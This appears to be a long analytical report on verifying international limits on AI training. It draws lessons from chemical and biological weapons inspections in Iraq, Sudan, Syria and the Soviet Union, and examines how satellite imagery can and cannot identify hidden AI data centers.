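Inspectors tested the warhead claim by analyzing the remains of 45 special missile warheads, which Iraq had blown up and buried in the desert. Iraq said that 25 had held biological agents and 20 a mixture of alcohols. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) reports the results, including those from earlier tests at the site where Iraq said it had dumped its VX.

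| Laboratory and date | What it tested | Residues of agents | Residues of a decontamination compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1997 | Declared production equipment and dump site | VX degradation products; a VX stabilizer at the dump | None reported |
| United States, spring 1998 | 46 warhead fragments | VX degradation products on some | None |
| United States, summer 1998 | 43 different fragments | None | In five samples |
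| France, summer 1998 | 40 other fragments | A nerve agent degradation product in one sample | Yes |
| Switzerland, summer 1998 | The same 40 as France | None | Yes |

Iraq accepted the American laboratory's findings from the dump because they confirmed its claim that it had poured VX away there. When the same laboratory found similar chemicals on the warheads, Iraq said American scientists had fabricated the evidence, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq And UNSCOM Wait for Final VX Verdict* (1998).

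The laboratories' results conflict less than they appear to, because the laboratories mostly tested different fragments and an explosion may not spread residue evenly. Still, chance does not easily explain the difference. If one fragment in ten carried detectable VX residue, independently of the others, all 43 fragments in the second American batch would test clean only about 1 percent of the time. The real probability is somewhat higher, since several fragments came from the same warhead. But the later samples also contained unidentified compounds that were absent from the first batch, and the experts who reviewed the results found no obvious explanation. The American laboratory rechecked its work and ruled out cross-contamination.

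The one French finding was disputed. French experts noted that the compound could also have come from something like a detergent, but American experts knew of no commercial product that would leave it. The French laboratory also could not confirm its earlier report of related compounds in two samples, and withdrew it.

Twenty-one experts from seven countries, including Russia, China and France, met with UNSCOM staff in October 1998 and unanimously judged all the data valid. They concluded that the VX residues conflicted with Iraq's declaration that the warheads had never held a chemical agent. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal* noted that only the American laboratory had found definitive evidence of VX.

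In the experts' report, the evidence that the warheads had held VX is weaker than the evidence that they had held something other than alcohols. All three laboratories found residues of a decontamination compound, which is hard to explain if the warheads had held only alcohols. French experts suggested that Iraq might have used the compound on biological weapons. UNSCOM replied that the fragments came from the burial site for chemical warheads, and that Iraq had declared different chemicals for biological decontamination. The VX conclusion depends much more on a single batch tested only in the country that was Iraq's main adversary.

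The Jamestown Foundation reported that UNSCOM kept small samples of VX in its Baghdad laboratory, and that Russian officials later hinted the inspectors might have used them to fabricate evidence. Its account includes no evidence for this. A laboratory needs real VX for comparison when it tests for traces, but keeping the samples in the same country as the evidence gave Iraq's defenders an argument that better arrangements could have prevented.

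Iraq had also destroyed the warheads and many of the records without witnesses. The United Nations overview warns that such uncertainties may never be resolved.

### The Al-Shifa factory

On 20 August 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Two weeks earlier, bombs had killed more than 200 people at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. US officials linked the factory to Osama bin Laden and to VX. According to The Independent, their only hard evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the plant. The sample had tested positive for EMPTA, a VX precursor.

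CBS News' *Sudan Plant* reported that American officials said the only known use of EMPTA was in making the nerve gas VX. Within a week the OPCW, the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, had contradicted them, according to a New York Times report cited by WSWS (1998), a socialist news site strongly opposed to the strike. The convention lists EMPTA as a Schedule 2 chemical, which leaves room for commercial uses. Finding EMPTA would still have been suspicious, because no such use was common.

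It was also uncertain whether there had been any EMPTA. The factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned a study in which investigators sampled 13 locations, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole plant, WSWS (1999) reported. European laboratories looked for EMPTA and for EMPA, the compound that EMPTA breaks down into, and found neither. One laboratory also added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and could recover less than 2 percent of it after five days, Rouhi reports. But EMPA probably lasts for years, as the very similar iPMPA had at Birjinni. If the factory had been spilling EMPTA, its drains should have contained EMPA.

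A laboratory reportedly analyzed the American sample a month after the agent collected it. If the EMPTA had kept breaking down at the rate in the experiment, less than one part in ten billion would have remained by then. This does not prove that the result was false, because breakdown in soil often slows with time, and cold storage would also have slowed it. Judging the result would require knowing how the agent stored the sample, which the US government did not disclose.

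Idris's study also has weaknesses, because he paid for it and the investigators worked in the ruins after the strike. The agent had taken the American sample outside the factory, so the sample could have picked up a chemical from somewhere else. According to the New York Review of Books article on the case, a former al-Qaeda member's testimony partly corroborates the claim that the group was working on chemical weapons in Khartoum. That makes the American suspicion more reasonable, but chemical weapons work somewhere in Khartoum would not show that the factory the missiles hit was involved.

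Possible explanations for the soil result include secret production, a legitimate product, contamination from elsewhere, a laboratory error and a mislabeled sample. A second team could have narrowed them down. Within a month of the strike, Human Rights Watch (1998) urged President Clinton to support a UN inspection of the site. Human Rights Watch later recorded that the United States rejected Sudan's calls for a UN investigation and would not let an independent laboratory test the soil. Idris sued, but the court held that the president's decision was immune from suit "whether inaccurate or not", according to the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America*, so it never had to decide what was in the soil.

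The public evidence against the factory was weak. The US government may have had more evidence that it kept secret, but evidence that other governments are not allowed to check can do little to persuade them, and an arms agreement depends on persuading them.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the convention in 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Al-Bab (2025) reports that Syria disclosed 41 facilities at 23 sites. By the following summer, ships had carried the declared chemicals out of the country, and the OPCW later confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities.

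The OPCW had confirmed only the destruction of what Syria had declared, but many people took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left. OPCW inspectors kept finding gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. They had settled only 7 by June 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

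After Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let inspectors go where they asked. The OPCW has information suggesting that more than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in the chemical weapons program, beyond the 26 Syria had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20, taken 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts. At one undeclared location they dug into decaying barrels buried in the soil. The first samples, from August 2025, contained a chemical warfare agent and its degradation product. Four more, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. The OPCW report does not name the agents, but the presence of an agent and its degradation product in the same barrels is strong evidence of old stock.

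Much of the other evidence did not depend on chemical analysis. The authorities handed over 37 boxes of documents, and the last three contained more than 7,500 pages. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta*, 2026). Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the find confirmed that the former government had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*).

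Syria then amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty chemical munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the state news agency article *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026). An empty bomb may hold little for a chemist to analyze, but inspectors can recognize its design from the wreckage of earlier attacks.

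The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August, its teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). In late November, Syria destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to a report for a state news agency (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

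The accounting is still difficult even with a cooperative government. In May 2026, 19 of the 26 issues were still open, the same number as a year earlier. Earlier in 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after somebody reported them to the inspectors, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The old government had 11 years to move or destroy things, and the new one may not know where everything is.

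### Sampling and custody

A chemical with only one plausible source is still useless as evidence if the instrument misidentified it. In 1991, after the Gulf War, troops tested a tank at a girls' school in Kuwait with several kinds of detector. Many of the tests indicated mustard gas, and two specialized reconnaissance vehicles also gave alarms for phosgene, according to the US Department of Defense's *Kuwaiti Girls' School* (1998). A British newspaper reported a container full of mustard gas in Kuwait City. The sampling team kept the samples in authorized hands until they reached Porton Down, where chemists found the tank's contents consistent with nitric acid and found no sign of any chemical agent, according to the department's 2001 version of the report. The same liquid had probably caused false alarms in several detectors, which made the alarms seem to confirm one another.

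Splitting a sample between laboratories guards against this kind of mistake and makes accusations of fraud harder to sustain. After a woman died in the Syrian town of Saraqeb in April 2013, the OPCW split tissue samples from her body between a German and a Dutch laboratory, according to *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013*. If UNSCOM had split its first batch of warhead samples among the American, French and Swiss laboratories, Iraq would have had to argue that all three had made the same error, or that somebody had tampered with the fragments beforehand.

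Chemical traces range from iPMPA, which almost nothing but sarin leaves, to chlorine, which is widely used to treat water. The chemistry limits what a trace can prove, but its value as evidence also depends on who took the sample, who held it and whether anyone else could repeat the test. Inspectors and the inspected state can agree on sampling, custody and retesting before a dispute arises. There was no such agreement for Al-Shifa, and the strike destroyed much of the factory before an independent team could examine it.

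## How were programs exposed when nothing they used was unique to weapons?

Biological weapons programs are the closest precedent for AI training, because they run almost entirely on ordinary equipment. Brewers, dairies and vaccine makers grow microbes in steel tanks called fermenters, and the same tanks can grow anthrax. UNMOVIC, the UN body that took over from UNSCOM, wrote in its summary *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005) that such equipment has "no unique features or markers" that identify forbidden work. The buildings are hardly more distinctive. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* describes a Soviet anthrax factory in Kazakhstan that had ten fermenters, each four stories high, but that nobody could have recognized from the outside.

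Germs leave spores and fragments of DNA, so biological weapons programs are somewhat easier to detect than AI training. But a state that expects inspectors can disinfect its tanks. In Iraq and the Soviet Union, the most important evidence came from quantities, paperwork, witnesses and contradictory accounts. American analysts later used the same kinds of evidence to accuse Iraq of things it had not done.

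### The animal-feed factory

In 1988, Iraq built its main biological weapons factory, Al Hakam, in the desert about 60 kilometers from Baghdad. Foreign companies had largely built Iraq's chemical weapons complex, and their presence had exposed its purpose, so Iraq kept foreigners away from Al Hakam. The secrecy worked well enough that coalition aircraft did not bomb the plant in the 1991 Gulf War. By then it had produced thousands of liters of anthrax and botulinum toxin, a poison that paralyzes muscles.

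In May 1991 Iraq declared Al Hakam a civilian plant. It eventually settled on two products, single-cell protein (dried microbes for animal feed) and a biopesticide made from a bacterium that kills insects. Before the first UN biological team arrived, Iraq removed documents, rearranged equipment and decontaminated the buildings. Scientists had to sign a paper accepting execution if they revealed the program, according to Smithson.

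Inspectors first visited the site in September 1991. They took several samples, which a single laboratory tested and found clean. They also noticed anti-aircraft units, bunker-like structures, unusually wide gaps between buildings and a weak business case for the products. They suspected that Iraq had planned the site as the next stage of a weapons program, but they had no evidence that Iraq had made any weapons there.

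The plant lacked the sealed rooms and filtered ventilation that protect workers from dangerous germs, which seemed to count strongly in Iraq's favor. French and Russian inspectors argued that a weapons factory would need them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze*. American and British inspectors thought Iraq wanted inspectors to conclude that the plant did not make weapons. Jonathan Tucker, who visited in 1995, believed that Iraq had deliberately put its workers at risk to avoid an obvious signature. Iraq later said only that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination. Inspectors who took the missing equipment as evidence of innocence had judged the plant by their own countries' safety standards. It would have been good evidence only if no weapons maker was willing to work without such equipment.

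Comparing Al Hakam with a legitimate factory gave mixed results. Its fermenters held a few thousand liters, whereas Richard Spertzel, who headed UNSCOM's biological team, said most protein producers scoffed at anything under 100,000. But Iraq was designing larger fermenters, and a factory that is still growing will have small ones. The biopesticide was also odd. Under an electron microscope, the bacteria lacked the crystals that poison insects, and the particles were fine enough to drift on the wind, which would help a weapon spread but make a pesticide less useful on a field.

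Here too there was an innocent explanation. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, its history of the program, records that some batches killed fewer than a quarter of the test larvae, possibly because the bacteria lost the gene for the poison as they multiplied. Farmers complained about the fine powder, and the plant intended to switch to larger granules. A weapons team practicing its drying technique could be expected to make bad pesticide, but so could an incompetent factory under trade sanctions.

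### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq could not explain its purchases nearly as well. Laboratories feed bacteria a powder called growth medium, and hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. In 1988 an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes, and Iraq told UNSCOM that it was for hospitals.

In April 1995, UNSCOM explained in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) why Iraq's purchase of bacterial growth medium did not match its hospitals' needs. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted at least 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the powder for four or five years. Hospitals usually buy it in packages of up to 1 kilogram because it spoils quickly once opened, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The shipment also left out the types that hospitals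 used most, and the types it contained were suitable for growing anthrax and producing botulinum toxin.

Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had meanwhile kept buying small packages through its own import office. In one case, it ordered a few kilograms of two types only months after the other agency had bought 2.25 tonnes of the same two types.

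The inspectors then accounted for growth medium as the IAEA does for uranium. They found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes unaccounted for. (Some later accounts give 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing because they include purchases from other years.) Iraq said it had sent the missing powder to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it and all the records after the Gulf War. The rioters would have had to destroy some 85 years' supply. None had gone to hospitals in areas without riots, such as Baghdad, and Iraq had not tried to resupply the hospitals that lost theirs, although it still had 22 tonnes. When inspectors asked for proof, Iraq produced delivery documents and later admitted it had "recreated" them.

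UNSCOM could test these claims because others, including Iraq's suppliers, had kept records that Iraq could not destroy. In December 1994 it asked several governments about sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel supplied copies of documents on 10 tonnes of growth medium from the British company Oxoid, according to JTA's *Israeli intelligence helped U.N. obtain Iraqi confession*.

Foreign records also weakened the argument about ventilation, because they showed that Iraq had ordered a powerful ventilator of the kind the French and Russian inspectors expected in a weapons plant. UNSCOM established that it was meant for Al Hakam, although Iraq never installed it. The original design also included fine filters for the air entering and leaving an animal house. Iraq said the filters were to stop animal diseases from spreading, but the building supposedly held only animals for feeding trials.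 Iraq had also given the supplier of one fermenter a false certificate naming a different site as the destination.

Interviews added to the suspicion. Al Hakam employed the whole biological team from Salman Pak, a site where Iraq admitted it had done military research on germs. Government minders sat in on the interviews and signaled to the scientists with gestures and coughs. Even so, some scientists could not explain the details of their supposedly civilian jobs, and others changed their stories partway through.

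None of this showed that anyone had grown anthrax at Al Hakam. In its April report, UNSCOM concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials for weapons and used some of them. But each of Iraq's explanations required another unlikely event, and the events did not fit together. A mistaken order might explain the quantity, but not the later purchases or the forged deliveries.

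### What the evidence achieved, and what it missed

The timing mattered as much as the arithmetic. In March 1995, at least two members of the UN Security Council were pressing to lift the trade sanctions on Iraq. The growth medium convinced those members that Iraq was hiding a major program, according to the article *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*. Iraq badly wanted the sanctions lifted, but it now had to satisfy the council about its biological work first.

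On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents at Al Hakam but denied putting any into weapons. UNSCOM's next report, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of October, records that Iraq repeated the denial on 4 August in a supposedly complete account. Three days later Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the program, fled to Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the account and admitted to filling 25 missile warheads and 166 bombs, a figure it later lowered to 157. Senior Iraqi officials blamed Kamel for hiding the facts. The accounting had exposed the production, but Iraq admitted to the weapons only after one of the few people who knew everything had left the country.

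Inspectors eventually found physical evidence in 1996, when samples from disposal and dump sites at Al Hakam showed raised levels of anthrax spores. UNMOVIC criticized the early sampling as too limited, and more extensive sampling might have found the spores years earlier.

The inspectors missed two other sites. One was a vaccine plant at Al Daura that a foreign company had built to fight foot-and-mouth disease in cattle. Iraq used its fermenters to make about 5,400 liters of concentrated botulinum toxin from November 1990 to mid-January 1991. Inspectors visited the plant repeatedly from 1991 and recognized that it could make such agents, but concluded that it was legitimate because nobody had altered its original design. They learned about the toxin production when Iraq disclosed it in August 1995. This case resembles AI training more closely than Al Hakam does, because a lawful data center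 could do a few weeks of forbidden work and then return to its usual business.

Intelligence tips did not help much either. Governments sent inspectors to a number of suspected sites, but none had been part of the program. The governments' lists did not include Al Hakam, Al Daura or the other missed site.

### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. A case study from Middlebury College counts 61 deaths and 11 survivors over six weeks, and other counts are somewhat higher. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American officials suspected the victims had breathed in spores from a military laboratory in the city. If so, the Soviet Union was probably violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had helped to found and had been in force since 1975.

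Some influential American scientists found the meat story believable, according to *Anthrax in the U.S.S.R* (2011), a short online history. Anthrax is a disease of livestock, people catch it from infected animals, and animals near Sverdlovsk had died of it that spring, so bad meat was a plausible cause of the outbreak.

The accusation also seemed unlikely because Western governments widely assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would have little use for germ weapons. The American evidence was secret and second-hand. A 1980 Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) report relied on four Soviet informants, and the CIA's chief of arms control later said that American estimates of the Soviet program "went beyond the evidence too many times".

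Sverdlovsk's hospitals had good evidence of how the victims were infected. Anthrax that enters through the lungs causes a different illness from anthrax that enters through the gut. One of the four informants, a physician, had talked to doctors treating the victims, and the symptoms did not fit anthrax from infected meat. Smithson also reports that seven or eight reservists who had been inside the military complex died of the lung form. About ten days after the accident, a local health official told doctors that infected meat was the cause. The KGB confiscated the patients' records, so outside scientists had nothing to check that explanation against.

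Insiders began to supply the missing information a decade later. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a huge secret effort. In January 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program's supposedly civilian branch, defected to the United States later that year. He told PBS Frontline that workers at the Sverdlovsk facility had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter.

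Even a president's admission did not settle the matter, because Russian diplomats soon went back to blaming the meat. Settling it required evidence that did not depend on any official's word.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, went to the city with a team that included Russian scientists. They had no hospital records, so they knocked on doors and asked families where the victims had been. "Everybody gave them tea and cake," Meselson said of the team's female investigators, as quoted by Brickley in *Matthew Meselson*.

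*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most of the locations fell in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which was parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak.

A cloud of spores released at the facility would almost certainly produce this pattern. Bad meat could produce a cluster of cases around one shop or factory canteen, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for that cluster to start at a military laboratory, follow the wind and continue among animals in the countryside. The likelihood ratio in favor of a release is therefore very high, even though no single case would have been strong evidence. Soviet officials had settled on their story before anyone drew the map, and they could not change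 where the victims had been.

Meselson called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. The map proved where the spores came from but couldn't show why the laboratory had them, since the convention allows defensive research. The defectors and Yeltsin's admission were better evidence of the laboratory's purpose. PBS Frontline noted that Western inspectors had never been allowed into the facility.

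The Soviet case also shows how long a large group can keep a secret. About 65,000 people worked in the program, according to Smithson, but most knew only their own part of it, and they could expect severe punishment for talking. The branch where Pasechnik and Alibek worked was founded in 1973, and 16 years passed before a high-level member defected. An agreement on AI could at least protect people who report violations, which Soviet law never did.

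### Aluminum tubes and trailers

In 2001 Iraq tried to import 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes through a middleman, and the shipment was seized in the Middle East. The Iraqi agent claimed the tubes were for making race car parts in Lebanon, according to a book extract published by National Review. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Albright (2003) recalls that in 2002 President George W. Bush and his officials presented the tubes as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program.

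The race car story was false, but the lie revealed little about what the tubes were for. UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying them for any purpose, so an Iraqi agent would have needed a cover story whether they were for centrifuges or ordinary rockets.

The tubes' dimensions were much more informative. The Washington Post (2003) reported two months before the invasion that the tubes were a perfect fit for an 81-millimeter rocket Iraq had been making for two decades. Iraq had bought the same kind of tube for rockets in the 1980s, and experts said that some of the new ones had an inscription that included the word "rocket".

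The CIA had compared the tubes to a centrifuge designed in the 1950s by Gernot Zippe, but analysts at the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories build centrifuges, disagreed. According to Leading to War, a website critical of the case for the invasion, the department's experts consulted Zippe and found that the tubes did not match his design because the walls were three times too thick and the diameter was too small. All the agencies agreed that Iraq could have modified the tubes to make centrifuges, but that showed only that the accusation was possible.

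After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for forbidden weapons, concluded that the best explanation for the tubes was that they were meant for rockets. It also judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapons design since 1991.

The evidence seemed stronger for two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes, because American forces had captured them in spring 2003. A joint CIA and DIA paper in May identified them as mobile plants for making biological agents. Officials told reporters that they had considered and rejected innocent uses, including making hydrogen, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraqi trailers called strongest evidence of biological weapons*.

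Their reading depended heavily on one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer who claimed to have managed a mobile plant and who identified photographs of the trailers. He described production runs timed for the Muslim holy day, when the UN did not inspect, and an accident that killed 12 technicians. The CIA paper suggested that the trailers were second- or third-generation versions of the plants he had described, which allowed analysts to explain away differences between the trailers and his account. Because the analysts relied on his account to interpret the trailers, the trailers were weak evidence that it was true.

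Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon official, told reporters that experts had "not found another plausible use" for a trailer. American officials had made a similar claim about the chemical at Al-Shifa. But the DIA's own engineers had not reached that conclusion about the trailer, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003). The Iraq Survey Group (2004) later judged the chemical engineer's reliability "highly questionable". Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the group found the trailers impractical for making biological agents and decided that Iraq had almost certainly built them to produce hydrogen, probably for weather balloons.

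Iraq's history probably made these errors easier. It had hidden calutrons, VX and Al Hakam, so analysts reasonably started out thinking it was likely to be hiding something else. But the evidence about the tubes and trailers was weaker than the evidence about Al Hakam. UNSCOM had tested Al Hakam's civilian explanation in detail, down to the size of the drums, and found that it failed. With the tubes, the rocket explanation fitted the measurements better than the nuclear one. UNMOVIC concluded from Al Hakam that an inspection team needs people who know the civilian industry, such as experts in single-cell protein, as well as people who know weapons. That lesson applies to the trailers too, since an expert who has worked only on weapons may not recognize a hydrogen generator.

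### How many years it took

| Case | What did most to settle it | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hakam | Growth-medium accounts, foreign sales records | First inspection, September 1991 | Iraq admits production, July 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Al Daura vaccine plant | Iraq's own admission | First inspection, September 1991 | August 1995 | 3 years 11 months |
| Soviet program | Defectors, Yeltsin's admission | Convention in force, 1975 | January 1992 | About 17 years |
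| Sverdlovsk deaths | Interviews and a map of victims | April 1979 | November 1994 | 15 years 7 months |
| Aluminum tubes | Dimensions, earlier rocket purchases | Seizure, 2001 | Survey Group report, September 2004 | About 3 years |
| Trailers | Examination of the equipment | CIA and DIA paper, May 2003 | Survey Group report, September 2004 | 1 year 4 months |

Most of this time was spent getting access to evidence rather than analyzing it. Doctors in Sverdlovsk could have ruled out meat as the source within days, and a map of the victims would have been easier to draw in 1979 than in 1992. UNSCOM did not ask other governments for sales records until more than three years after its first visit to Al Hakam, and Iraq's admission came about seven months after that request.

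Seven months would still be slow for AI. A large cluster can cross a compute threshold within a month, so an investigation that began by writing to suppliers would usually end long after the training did. Inspectors would need to have the records before the run began.

A state can also learn from being caught. Iraq had trouble importing growth medium from 1990, and its scientists developed a way to make it from local whey, cornstarch and corn liquor, according to Smithson. Former inspectors told The Christian Science Monitor in 2002 that export documents would be much less useful the next time, because Iraq could now make its own medium and critical equipment.

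## Can a hidden AI data center be told from other buildings?

A large AI data center would be harder to overlook than Iraq's main biological weapons factory, which was missing from the lists of suspected sites that governments gave inspectors. The data center needs a large power supply, and because its chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, it also needs enough cooling equipment to remove that heat. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

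### What an analyst can see from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public database of AI data centers uses three features together to distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. The first is cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top and sit on the roof or around the building. The second is a row of plainer boxes along a wall, which are usually diesel generators for power cuts. The third is a substation, which in the United States looks like a gray yard full of electrical equipment. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables coming out still reveal it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a similarly large building with only trucks around it is probably a warehouse.

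The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing the building can hold. Analysts identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each can remove. They then calculate

power available to the computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Manufacturers' data suggest that the result could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. But where Epoch AI could compare its model with other evidence, the estimates came out at 77 to 118 percent of the reference value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin the analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

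A large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so satellites have many chances to photograph it before it opens. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of computers the builders plan to install. Satellite images can also expose false statements. On 21 April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image taken 18 days earlier, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. An inspectorate could check a declared opening date in the same way.

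There is less to see once a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a complex in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts judged that its buildings had begun operating because they saw colored smears left in the images by moving fans, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. Infrared images might be better evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images at 3.5-meter resolution, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves testing them on data centers to future research.

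### The same heat from different work

None of these methods shows what the computers are doing. A chip drawing 700 watts gives off 700 watts of heat whether it is training a model, running one for customers or simulating the weather. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

That may be slightly too pessimistic, because AI chips produce more heat per square meter than most other computers. At Horinger, builders cleared land for three zones at once. Two later got the amount of cooling that AI work needs and the third did not, so Epoch AI counts only those two as AI sites. Dense cooling is therefore some evidence that a building holds AI chips rather than ordinary cloud servers. It is much weaker evidence against a cryptocurrency mine, which also runs densely packed, hot processors day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten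 cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. Backup generators may help distinguish the two, since a mine can stop during a power cut without interrupting service to customers and so has less need for them.

Even if an analyst is sure a building holds AI chips, the images can't show whether the chips are training models. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train models there. If it later did train models there, the building and its cooling equipment would look the same.

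Satellite images often don't show who is using the chips either. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images and a draft air permit to estimate that a Nebraska site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips and 237 megawatts of power. It names Google as the owner and lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user, but marks the user as "speculative".

Aerial photographs can prove a violation when the rule concerns something visible. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but a photograph taken from a plane in 2025 showed 35. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation of the permit, and xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Aerial photographs could also be used to check a limit on a site's power supply, but not a rule about training.

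During training, chips must constantly share their adjustments to the model's weights, which produces distinctive network traffic between machines inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the traffic entering and leaving the building is modest and intermittent, and at best a weak signal.

### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, but that detection gets much worse below that size. This is mainly because smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

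| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment | Data centers at least this large, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Small air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

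The data center counts come from a 2023 study and are probably too low, especially for China. A facility of the smallest size fits in a 12-meter container.

A 10-megawatt data center needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, and a cooling tower is unusual for a building that size. According to US survey data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. If every data center of this size had a tower, finding one at a smaller building would give a likelihood ratio of roughly 33 at most (1/0.03) in favor of a data center, compared with about 2.3 at a larger building.

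A ratio of 33 helps narrow a search but is too low to support an accusation. If one building in 10,000 were a secret data center, seeing a cooling tower at a smaller building would raise the probability to about 1 in 300. The true ratio may be higher, since the tall arrays of towers at data centers are rarer than cooling towers in general. Generators and a substation would raise the odds further, but by less than multiplying their separate ratios would suggest, because buildings with heavy machinery often have all three.

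The 10-megawatt figure rests on one small test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to sort satellite images into data centers and other buildings. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

The four misses could be chance, since a program that could find half of all such small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report no false-alarm rate for the program, so readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio from its results. They acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller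 sites.

Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then confirms them with images. For example, a newspaper report led its analysts to search Madison County, Mississippi, for new Amazon data centers. They found a large area of cleared land and recognized the buildings on it by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret site would have no press coverage and perhaps no resemblance to a known site. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic.

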